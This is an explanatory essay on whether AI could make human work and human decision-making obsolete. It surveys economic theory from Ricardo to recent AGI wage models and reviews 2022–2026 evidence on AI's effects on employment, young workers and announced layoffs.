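# Does AI threaten to make human labour and human decision-making obsolete?

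## What would it mean for human work and human decisions to become obsolete?

People do the work and make the decisions in an economy and a state, and artificial intelligence (AI) could in principle replace them in both roles. People have worried for two centuries that machines would replace workers. The worry about decisions is more recent and concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act on their own, for example by sending messages or making payments. A firm might let agents choose its suppliers and set its prices, and a ministry might let them grant or refuse benefits. Some writers expect automated institutions of this kind to work faster than human ones and to be accountable to nobody. Others expect law, courts, elections, ownership and slow adoption to keep people in charge.

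### Six claims about obsolescence

The prediction that AI will make people obsolete could mean at least six different things, and people often move from one to another as if each implied the rest. An imaginary office that decides claims for housing benefit shows how much they differ. A task is a unit of work, and a job is a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine may do while a person does the rest.

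1. Machines can do a task. An agent can read an application, compare the payslips with the stated income and fill in the record. The caseworker's job also includes phoning a landlord, calming an angry claimant at the counter and defending a refusal before a tribunal. Ethan Mollick, who tested Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest public model of the AI company Anthropic, makes the general point in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*: in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many. Even within computer work, Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, warn that the usual tests consist of self-contained, well-defined assignments, so a high score would not mean that AI could run a profession from end to end.

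2. It pays to use the machines. The office may find the agent capable and still not buy it, because its records sit in an old system or because someone would have to check every output. Price matters too. Many tasks cannot justify the cost of Fable 5.2, in the judgement of Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. That can change quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, says its GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional assignments at about 5% of the estimated cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

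3. People lose their jobs. Suppose the agent does pay for itself. The office may still keep all its staff, because it has a year's backlog and the caseworkers can now make the home visits that nobody had time for.

4. Labour's share of income falls. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. If the office dismisses thirty caseworkers and they find other work at similar pay, the share barely moves. It can also fall with no dismissals at all, when profits grow faster than wages.

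5. People no longer make the decisions. A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given choice. Profits may have outgrown wages across the whole country, and the office may have shrunk to a tenth of its old size, while a named official still holds the right to grant or refuse each claim and the agent only prepares the file.

6. People can no longer correct the decisions. Now let the office give the agent the decision right as well, so that no person looks at a claim before the money goes out. A claimant can still appeal, a tribunal can still overturn the refusal, and a minister can still switch the system off. People have lost control only when these routes have closed, or remain open on paper and no longer work.

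The claims also don't have to come true in this order, because people can lose control of decisions without first losing their work. The office could give software the right to decide while keeping every caseworker on the payroll to type in the facts and post the letters.

The last claim needs stricter terms than the others, because "accountability" ordinarily means little more than good conduct. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the benefits office, the actor is the official who refused the claim, or the office as a whole. The tribunal is one forum, and a parliamentary committee, an audit office or even a journalist can be another.

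Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential to accountability, since without it the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal, as when an unwritten rule obliges a minister to resign. They can also come from a body other than the forum, as when an ombudsman with no power to punish reports to a parliament that has it. Transparency alone is not enough, because the office could publish all of its software without owing anyone in particular an explanation.

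An AI agent only partly meets Bovens's definition of accountability. It can explain a decision on request, but fines, dismissal and damage to reputation fall on people and organisations. An automated office therefore remains accountable in Bovens's sense only if some person or organisation is responsible for each decision and can face such consequences.

An institutional check, such as a court, an election, an audit or a board, lets one body stop, correct or punish another. Many checks are also forums, and Bovens counts the power to block or amend a decision among the consequences a forum can impose. But an arrangement can be one without being the other. Voters can remove a government without listening to its explanation, and a committee can hear a full explanation but lack the votes to act on it.

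### The worry about labour, from Ricardo to Leontief

In 1821 the English economist David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in which he said he no longer believed that labour-saving machines benefited every class. He had thought they did because the capital that had employed workers in one trade would go on to employ them in another. His counter-example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays a year's wages. The workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, and the capitalist lives on the £2,000 profit.

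One year he has half the workers build a machine. By the end of the year he owns a machine worth £7,500 and necessaries worth £7,500. After consuming his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages. His capital is still £20,000 and his profit is still £2,000, but he can now employ well under half as many people as before.

The sum depends on treating wages as an advance from the employer's stock of provisions, an idea economists later dropped. Ricardo's more durable point is that an owner can have good reason to install a machine that leaves workers worse off. He did not think this would usually happen, because inventions arrive gradually and cheaper goods let owners save more and hire again. He also opposed any discouragement of machinery, because it would drive capital abroad. Capital kept at home would always create some demand for labour, he argued, since "machinery cannot be worked without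 the assistance of men". Much of the present debate is about whether this is still true.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes gave the worry its modern name, technological unemployment, which he defined as unemployment that arises when people discover ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called it a temporary phase. He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, and that people might share out the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week. He reasoned that absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, would eventually be satisfied. He worried about how ordinary people would fill their leisure, but wrote almost nothing about how people who hardly worked would get an income.

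Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, imagined a sudden return to Paradise in which machines provide everything, nobody earns a wage, and everyone starves until society finds another way to distribute income. He also expected the displacement to last. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) predicted that people's role as the most important factor of production would decline, just as tractors had reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming.

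The history of the horse is a problem for the argument that labour which survived past technologies will survive new ones. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) recounts that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways and the telegraph spread. By 1960 only three million were left. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) reprints Leontief's remark that a farmer could not postpone the tractor by feeding his horses less oats. The human equivalent would be a worker who accepts lower pay and loses the job anyway.

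### Why it did not happen, and what may have changed

Leontief's employment forecast failed for at least three decades. US unemployment was above 10% when he published his first warning in 1982, and as Conversable Economist points out, it fell to 5.5% or lower several times in the years to 2016. One reason is that when a machine makes a product cheaper, people buy more of it, and the extra production needs workers. People also spent their gains on things that had not existed before. Average hours in US manufacturing fell from 67 a week in 1870 to under 42 by the mid-1940s, then stopped falling at that pace because few people would accept an earlier generation's medicine or housing in exchange for more free time. Farming employed a quarter or more of American workers in the 1930s and 2 to 3% by 1982, and most of those who left found other work. However, income inequality did rise after 1982,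 much as Leontief had feared.

All of these escape routes require some task for which an employer would still rather hire a person. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that demand for transport has grown enormously over the past century without preserving work for horses. Unlimited wants guarantee unlimited work only if people are needed to satisfy them. Economists had an easy reply to Leontief, which was that people can retrain for all kinds of jobs while a horse can only pull and carry. But as the magazine Commonweal observes, his comparison rests on the likeness between the engine and machine learning, and hardly at all on the likeness between workers and horses. Retraining doesn't help displaced workers if a machine can learn the new job as readily as they can.

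Leontief also thought that his own time was different, because computers were taking over mental work, and his examples were word processors and electronic banking. That is a good reason to be careful about claiming that this time is different, and the claim has to rest on what the machines can do.

At the end of 2026, AI systems can do much of what people do at a computer, though very unevenly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes an agent that fills in online forms and updates customer records, which is much of the clerical work in a benefits office. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and built a working operating system from an empty folder. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an agent's work on real freelance projects with a professional's.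 Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects at first and on 15.8% less than a year later. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* says that Fable 5.2 has since made another large gain on the index. AI does less well at everyday office work than these results might suggest. The research group Epoch AI gave models its own employees' tasks, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best model met 65% of the criteria for acceptable human work. The models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and poorly on tasks that called for judgement, and a manager would have sent back every piece of work. Epoch had already partly handed over one task, making basic charts, to AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026)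 reports that Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, which included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard for an employee. So artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the sense of AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do, does not yet exist. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but by a narrower definition that covers only intellectual tasks at a computer.

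The gap between 65% and an acceptable piece of work may close soon or slowly. Even if it closes, people will still differ from horses in ways unrelated to skill. Some customers will want a human teacher or therapist whatever the machines can do. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can own capital, vote and revolt. Ownership protects only those who have it, and the poorer half of the population has never owned much more than 5% of the wealth in any known society. Everyone else depends on political protection. Leontief assumed this when he joked that the disappearance of the horse caused no political problem because horses don't vote. A vote helps a displaced worker only while elected people control the offices that tax, pay and police, and while somebody can overrule those offices when they go wrong. According to the thesis of gradual disempowerment, people would lose that influence step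 by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaced them in the economy, the state and culture.

The two remaining questions are whether people will be needed and whether decision-makers, human or machine, will still be accountable to people. Answering one does not settle the other.

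## Would people still earn wages if machines could do every task?

People could still earn wages if machines could do every task, because computing capacity is costly and people's work would save some of it. But wages would no longer keep up with economic growth, and their share of national income would shrink towards zero. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives both results from a model of an economy with AGI. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

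### Labour measured in compute

The model rests on two assumptions. For every kind of work, some finite amount of compute could do what a person does. (Compute means computing capacity, together with the energy and machinery that physical work needs.) And the stock of compute grows without limit, though at any moment there is only so much of it. The amount completed of any one kind of work is then

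X = L + Q/α

where L is the number of people doing the work, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one person. If α is 10, thirty units of compute do the work of three people. Before AGI, α is infinite for much of what people do, because no quantity of machines could do it. AGI makes every α finite, which is different from making it worth paying.

Restrepo then divides work by whether economic growth requires it. Bottleneck work is work the economy cannot keep growing without. As output expands, either the amount of this work must expand too or its value climbs without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics, science and national security. Supplementary work is work that people value but growth does not depend on. Output can rise indefinitely while the amount of supplementary work stays the same and its price stays moderate.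 He thinks this may be true of hospitality, crafts, literature, customer support and academic economics.

Five results follow. First, compute ends up doing all the bottleneck work, because a growing economy needs ever more of it and the supply of people doesn't grow to match, although people may keep doing some of it alongside the machines. Second, some supplementary work may remain entirely human. Third, output becomes the sum of what compute produces and what people produce, and it grows as fast as compute does. Fourth, wages settle at or below the value of the compute that would replace the worker. Fifth, labour's share of income tends to zero. The third result explains the last two. Before AGI, labour and compute can multiply each other's output, so more machines make each worker more valuable. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, another machine adds to output without raising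 the worker's contribution.

Wages stay above zero because compute has other uses. An employer who hires a person frees the compute that would otherwise have done the job, and competition among employers pushes the wage up to what that compute is worth elsewhere. If the wage went any higher, employers would use the machine instead. Someone who can do several kinds of work earns most from the kind that takes the most compute to replicate.

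Work that isn't automated pays less than this ceiling. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's argument as a prediction that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough to replace, but Restrepo calls this an intriguing possibility for much of today's work. Such work stays with people because so many are available to do it that they cost less than the compute.

### A worked example

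Suppose that a unit of compute produces $2 of output an hour, that replacing one worker takes 10 units, and that the economy has 100 workers and 1,000 units of compute. Each worker does the work of 10 units and so earns $20 an hour. The 100 workers produce $2,000 an hour in total, as does the compute, so workers receive 50% of income. If compute grows to 100,000 units, it produces $200,000 an hour. The workers still produce $2,000 and earn $20 each, but their share of income falls to about 1%.

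The paper's title comes from how output changes when people stop working. If half the workers stay at home, output falls by 25 per cent in the first economy and by 0.5 per cent in the second.

The $20 wage could also fall, because it depends on how much compute a person's work takes to replicate compared with everyone else's. Suppose the 100 workers are typists, a small trade in a much larger economy, and a better algorithm cuts the compute needed to replace a typist from 10 units to 1, while all other work takes as much compute to replicate as before. Each typist now saves only 1 unit. The better algorithm also makes the whole economy slightly more productive, so a unit of compute yields a little more than before, about $2.05 if typing accounts for a constant 1% of spending. The wage therefore falls almost tenfold, from $20 to $2.05, unless the typists can move to work that takes more compute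 to replicate. If every kind of work instead took a tenth as much compute to replicate, each unit would yield $20 and the wage would stay at $20.

The ceiling on wages is measured in units of compute, so it can still rise in dollars. When Restrepo extends the model to scientific research done by AI, new technology makes each unit of compute more productive, and his equations imply that wages rise too. If the yield per unit rose from $2 to $6, a $20 wage would rise to $60. The labour share would still tend to zero, because the owners of compute would gain from the higher yield and also have ever more compute.

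That limit is a long way off on the figures he cites. A human brain performs an estimated 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. A 2023 estimate put the combined capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second, which is the raw capacity of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Computer capacity might eventually reach 10⁵⁴, and the brains of ten billion people would then be a negligible part of the total.

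### Comparative advantage

Optimists usually reply that people will always have well-paid work, whatever machines can do. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* observes that new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones, but this evidence comes from machines that could do only some things. The argument for expecting people to have work even if machines were better at everything comes from trade theory, and Ricardo gave it its classic form.

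Suppose that in an hour one unit of compute can complete either 20 tax returns or 10 difficult phone calls, while a person can complete one return or two calls. The machine is better at both, but it gives up two returns for every call it makes, while the person gives up only half a return. Together they get more done if the person makes the calls and the machine does the returns.

Restrepo replies that this division of labour can't last while compute keeps growing. The machines would complete more and more returns, while the number of calls would be limited to what people could make. If the economy needs both, calls eventually become so scarce that it is worth using some machines to make them too. From then on a call is worth two returns, because a machine could complete two returns in the time it takes to make one call. A person who makes two calls an hour therefore earns the value of four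 returns, however large the economy becomes. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, in which a very large country trading with a very small one can produce both goods and set their relative price.

Comparative advantage gives people something useful to do, but it sets no lower limit on what that work pays. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that wages could be too low to buy enough food even if the principle holds. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

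### Wages on the way to full automation

People working now have more reason to care about how wages change on the way to full automation than about where they end up. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by the compute a machine needs to perform them, and assume that the limit of what machines can do rises every year. Each advance pushes wages up by raising output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but also pushes them down by crowding workers into fewer tasks, which makes each worker's labour less valuable.

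The gain outweighs the crowding at first, but not later. In one example, where capital stays fixed at ten times the supply of labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and soon afterwards fall by about 85%. New investment counteracts the fall, because labour becomes scarce again once there is enough capital to complement it. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to the accumulation of capital, and on how difficult the hardest human tasks are. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases.

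| Scenario | Which tasks machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, with no end to the harder ones | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last task goes |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
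| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones slowly | Collapse, then start rising again around year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, the wage collapse is permanent. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the wage falls to little more than a third of its starting level and stays there while the economy grows by 18% a year. When they add automated research to the model, wages rise rapidly along with output, much as they do in Restrepo's extension. The permanent collapse occurs when the economy accumulates machines without improving its technology in any other way.

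Restrepo proves that total wages are higher after AGI than before it, which seems to contradict them, but "before" here means an economy with no compute at all. He imagines sending a few workers to a zone without AI, where they could produce whatever people produced before. An efficient economy would do this if it raised output, so these workers must already be producing at least as much where they are. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage under full automation is no lower than the wage with no automation. But workers lose everything that partial automation had added to their pay, and today's workers have had two centuries of partial automation. In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also doubt that workers would gain from moving from partial to full automation. They add that wages have historically fallen when automation took over the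 most expert parts of a job.

How abruptly pay falls depends on whether compute or algorithms are scarce. If the algorithms exist but compute is scarce, Restrepo finds that firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, although pay falls for a while in some occupations. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms are still missing, firms put each new algorithm to use at once. Workers' pay then always drops when the last task in their occupation is automated, because they lose the premium they had earned as the only ones who could do it.

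Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two and think it could take a long time. They cite a computer vision study which estimated that human workers would remain cheaper for decades at some tasks machines can already do, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. Their evidence on what machines can do is more dated. They gave the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 as an example of a field where progress might need vastly more compute, because the best AI scored 16% in 2025 against a human average of 62%. Later systems have scored far higher than 16%.

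### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti give another reason to expect a slow transition. Most production needs many tasks done together, and doing more of one barely makes up for a shortage of another. They call the scarcest tasks weak links. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, and unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%, because the rest of the economy would be no more productive. Unlimited machine labour for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, would raise output by less than a fifth.

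The effect on growth is also slow. Jones and Tonetti find that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, income per person in 2060 would be only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Even if the whole economy began to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth would not explode until around 2060. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than workers across American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

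Critics mostly dispute how fast the economy will grow. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes, and so expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to whether they regard weak links as a serious constraint.

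For wages, the more important question is whether machines will ever take over the last tasks that limit output. If machines eventually do 95% of tasks in unlimited quantities and only people can do the other 5%, output depends entirely on those people. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital's share of income then falls to zero and labour receives everything. If machines can do all the tasks, as in Restrepo's model, capital receives everything instead. Nobody could tell which case applies by watching the economy, because growth in the two cases is indistinguishable for the next 75 years if automation keeps to its historical pattern.

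### Work that only people can do

Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of compute could replace human labour in any task. To defend this, he asks the reader to imagine an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He doubts that anyone would insist on a human instead. In his view, a preference for human contact only raises α, the amount of compute needed to replace human labour in a task.

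That is plausible for therapy and medicine, where the patient mainly wants to get better. It's much less plausible where customers are paying specifically for a person to do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom no amount of compute would replace because people pay to see human struggle and achievement. They accept that this is consistent with Restrepo's account of growth, since an economy can grow without bound even if athletes are still human.

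Demand for services that only people can provide could change Restrepo's account of wages. If the owners of the 100,000 units of compute in the worked example spend 5% of their $200,000 an hour on such services, and all 100 workers provide them, the workers share $10,000 and earn $100 an hour each. If compute doubles, so does the wage, and the labour share stays just below 5% permanently. Under Restrepo's definitions these services would be bottleneck work, because their price rises without limit, and he assumes that there is no bottleneck work that only people can do.

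Whether there is any demand for human services depends on what rich people want. Thompson and colleagues note that as incomes have risen, spending has shifted towards health care, education and entertainment, which gives some support to the idea that this demand would grow. But the 5% could also go to a handful of people. Even if people love watching human footballers, only a few are needed, and everyone else would again earn only what it costs to replace them with compute.

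### Land, energy and the subsistence wage

Restrepo's proof that total wages rise assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources in the economy. He concedes that if land or energy were also scarce, workers in the imaginary zone without AI would have to compete with the machines for them. Such scarcity can lower wages. When Korinek and Suh add minerals in fixed supply to their business-as-usual scenario and give them a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years and then decline, even though there are always hard tasks left for people.

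Epoch AI takes this to its conclusion. Its argument uses a standard formula in which output depends on labour, capital and land:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

A is the level of technology, L is labour (human and artificial), K is capital and W is land, which is fixed. If L and K grow together, output grows more slowly than L does, and the wage falls. Suppose land earns a tenth of income, so that c is 0.1. If labour and capital both multiply a thousandfold with no change in technology, the wage halves and rents rise about five hundredfold, so an hour's work buys a thousandth as much land as before. Food takes a lot of land, so it becomes much less affordable. Better technology raises wages and rents in the same proportion in this formula, so it makes food affordable again only if it also produces much more food per hectare.

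For most of history, growth in the number of workers similarly kept people poor. But when wages fell below what people needed to live, some starved, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. Epoch AI points out that this floor would disappear if machines could do all the work, because wages could fall to the cost of running a machine, which may need less energy than a human body.

The timing is much less certain. Invention could outpace scarcity for a long while, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, and the essay predicts that wages will fall for good only when technology approaches its physical limits. But they could fall sooner if AI systems multiply faster than people can build the factories and railways that make labour productive. The essay estimates about a one in three chance that wages crash below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100, but it presents these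 figures as guesses rather than results of the formula. The long-run argument is stronger because it assumes only that some essential resource is finite and that invention eventually slows.

Restrepo answers that AGI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that even if it didn't, combined wages and rents would still rise. He says people own the land just as they own their labour. That is true of people as a group, but tenants don't receive the rent, so people whose wages fell below subsistence could survive only if they had other income, from property or from the state.

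### Deciding and judging

Priests, judges and lawmakers might keep their jobs simply because society wants humans in them. Korinek and Suh call these nostalgic jobs and calculate that enough of them would keep labour scarce and wages growing even after machines could do every task. In their simulation, a government that limits automation for this purpose gives up little output at first, but eventually almost all of what the economy could have produced. They also doubt that such limits would last, since it could become hard to justify leaving cases to human judges, for instance, if AI judges were demonstrably fairer and more consistent.

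Restrepo classes decision-making as bottleneck work and judicial work as supplementary, a difference that affects who would be in charge. He gives these only as examples and doesn't argue for them. If the classifications are right, machines will take over most decision-making, because an economy that grows with compute needs more decisions every year and a fixed number of people can't make them all. Courts could stay human, since he assumes the economy can grow without more supplementary work.

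The model does not cover decision rights. A company's owners could let AI agents choose every supplier and still keep the authority to overrule them. The value of that authority depends partly on the number of decisions per judge, which rises a hundredfold if decisions do and the number of judges stays the same. If disputes grew as fast as decisions, the value of a judge's time would rise without limit, judging would prove to be bottleneck work after all, and machines would take it over too. In this model, human courts survive only if most machine decisions never reach them.

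## What has AI done to employment so far?

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. In the United States, where most of the data come from, the unemployment rate was 4.1% in October 2026, and Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) notes that it has stayed below 5% since September 2021. The best evidence of harm is that firms now hire people in their early twenties less often for jobs that AI can partly do. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused.

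### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks a fixed set of ADP's client firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could take over their tasks.

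Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the group of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). The same calculation gave 15% with data up to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

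This gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers left or lost their jobs at a lower rate after 2022, and the rate fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay hardly diverged between the two groups, although the data leave out bonuses and shares.

To find out why the young are affected most, the researchers used Anthropic's records of what people ask its model Claude to do. Youth employment fell most in occupations where people have Claude do tasks for them. There was no such pattern in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work, though later usage data make this second result less clear. The proposed explanation is that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, more easily than tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people cannot easily write down or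 pass on. Consistent with this, employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and they give three reasons for caution.

One is education, because graduates are common in the most exposed occupations and scarce in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 percentage points to 9. It's hard to say which figure is better. If AI hurts graduates because it can do what they learned at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. If the pandemic damaged their education, the lower figure is closer to the truth.

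The trends also diverged before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, during a pandemic boom, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the earlier gain. But exposed occupations were already back at their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so the end of the boom doesn't explain the 17 points they have lost since.

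Finally, the 19% figure describes ADP's clients and should not be read as a national estimate. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a national household survey, and that smaller gap could not be distinguished from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services but different results for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the survey weights its respondents may explain part of the difference.

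French statistics show a similar pattern in at least one industry. Clubic's *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail* reports that employment of people aged 15 to 29 in the French IT sector fell by 7.4% in the year to the end of 2025, while the sector's output kept growing.

### The economy as a whole

The Budget Lab at Yale has found no effect of AI on the US labour market as a whole. For its first study, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, researchers measured how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The share of people working in the most vulnerable occupations was stable, whereas large-scale automation should have reduced it. Clubic adds that people from exposed occupations were not staying unemployed for longer, and that occupations were changing about as fast as they did when offices adopted personal computers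 and the internet. Yale's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Employers give a similar account. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys firms in its region every August. Its *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 61% of service firms now use AI, up from 40% in 2025 and 25% in 2024. Of the service firms using it, 4% had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months, compared with 1% a year earlier. About 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and about 13% had hired more. Over a third had retrained staff. No manufacturer reported layoffs due to AI.

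These firms make only limited use of AI, though. At the median service firm that has adopted AI, only 17% of workers use it, and three-quarters of service firms describe their investment as minimal to modest.

### Why studies of the same labour market disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between Stanford's payroll study and Yale's study is a matter of scale. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if they made up a full tenth of the workforce, a 21-point shortfall among that 57% would come to about 1.2% of all jobs, spread over three and a half years. That could easily be too small to show up in a national measure of the occupational mix. Yale's measure of unemployment by occupation also misses graduates who have never had a job, because they have no previous occupation to be counted under.

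The disagreement with another New York Fed study is harder to explain. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) compared online job advertisements for more and less exposed occupations from 2018 to 2025. Advertisements for exposed occupations declined relative to the rest, but the decline began before ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped growing after 2023, while the payroll gap kept widening. The study also did not find that firms had cut back on junior positions more than senior ones within exposed occupations.

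The two teams measured exposure differently. The New York Fed counts what people actually use AI to automate, which gives 40% of workers zero exposure, while the main Stanford measure estimates what a language model could do. But the Stanford results look much the same with usage data, so the choice of measure is unlikely to be the main reason the teams' results differ.

A likelier explanation is that job advertisements are an imperfect measure of hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI leads employers to post more vacancies they have less intention of filling. Firms can also fill "junior" posts with older people, so advertisements for these posts are an imperfect measure of young people's employment. Payroll records are a better guide to who has a job, but advertisements cover more employers.

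Interest rates complicate all these comparisons. The US central bank began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates tend to reduce hiring. On the available measure, however, the occupations most sensitive to interest rates are in fields such as construction, where AI exposure is low. Adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the Stanford estimate almost unchanged, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. But this test is limited because the measure comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies and consultancies.

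Remote work is another possible explanation for weak junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that it accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link.

Researchers who compare firms instead of occupations can reach the opposite conclusion. Semafor's *Debatable* cites a study by the corporate card company Ramp, which found that firms grew their workforce by 10.2% in the two years after adopting AI, and their entry-level staff by even more. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) records both weaker demand for exposed roles and faster growth at firms that adopt AI. These findings can both be true. Growing firms have more money and more reason to buy new tools, so their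 growth may have come first, and firms that use AI well may take business from competitors, who then hire less.

On the evidence so far, entry-level hiring has weakened in jobs exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible but unproven part of the cause. Some reviewers are more cautious. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and says it is too early to claim that AI has harmed particular groups.

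### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Newspapers often rely on a different source, the monthly count of announced job cuts by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. US employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). They attributed 20,992 of these cuts, or 28%, to AI. From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, about 21% of all cuts, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German market report on the figures.

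AI's share of announced job cuts has risen partly because employers have announced fewer cuts for other reasons. Total cuts fell by 41% from the same months of 2025. If the total had stayed level, the same number of AI cuts would have made up 12% of it.

The counts are weak evidence of AI's effect on employment. They record plans, some of which take years or never happen. They also depend on what employers choose to say, and a company that hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors it is modernising. Critics call this AI-washing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in February 2026 that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, according to Clubic.

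The monthly figures also vary far more than the use of AI could. Employers attributed 3,961 job cuts to AI in September, fewer than 1,300 in October (as implied by the running totals) and nearly 21,000 in November. A few large companies can cause a swing that large.

The counts can also understate AI's effect, because an employer that stops recruiting graduates doesn't announce it. If the payroll data are right, this kind of hiring cut is the main way AI has affected employment. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, told reporters that in November's announcements consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI, and that they were tying it to long-term plans.

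Employers attributed about 55,000 announced job cuts to AI in 2025. NDTV Profit's *15 Million Jobs At Risk From AI?* puts the official count of workers displaced from 2023 to 2025 at 7.4 million, or roughly 2.5 million a year. Even if AI caused all the cuts attributed to it, they amount to about 2% of the displacement in an average year.

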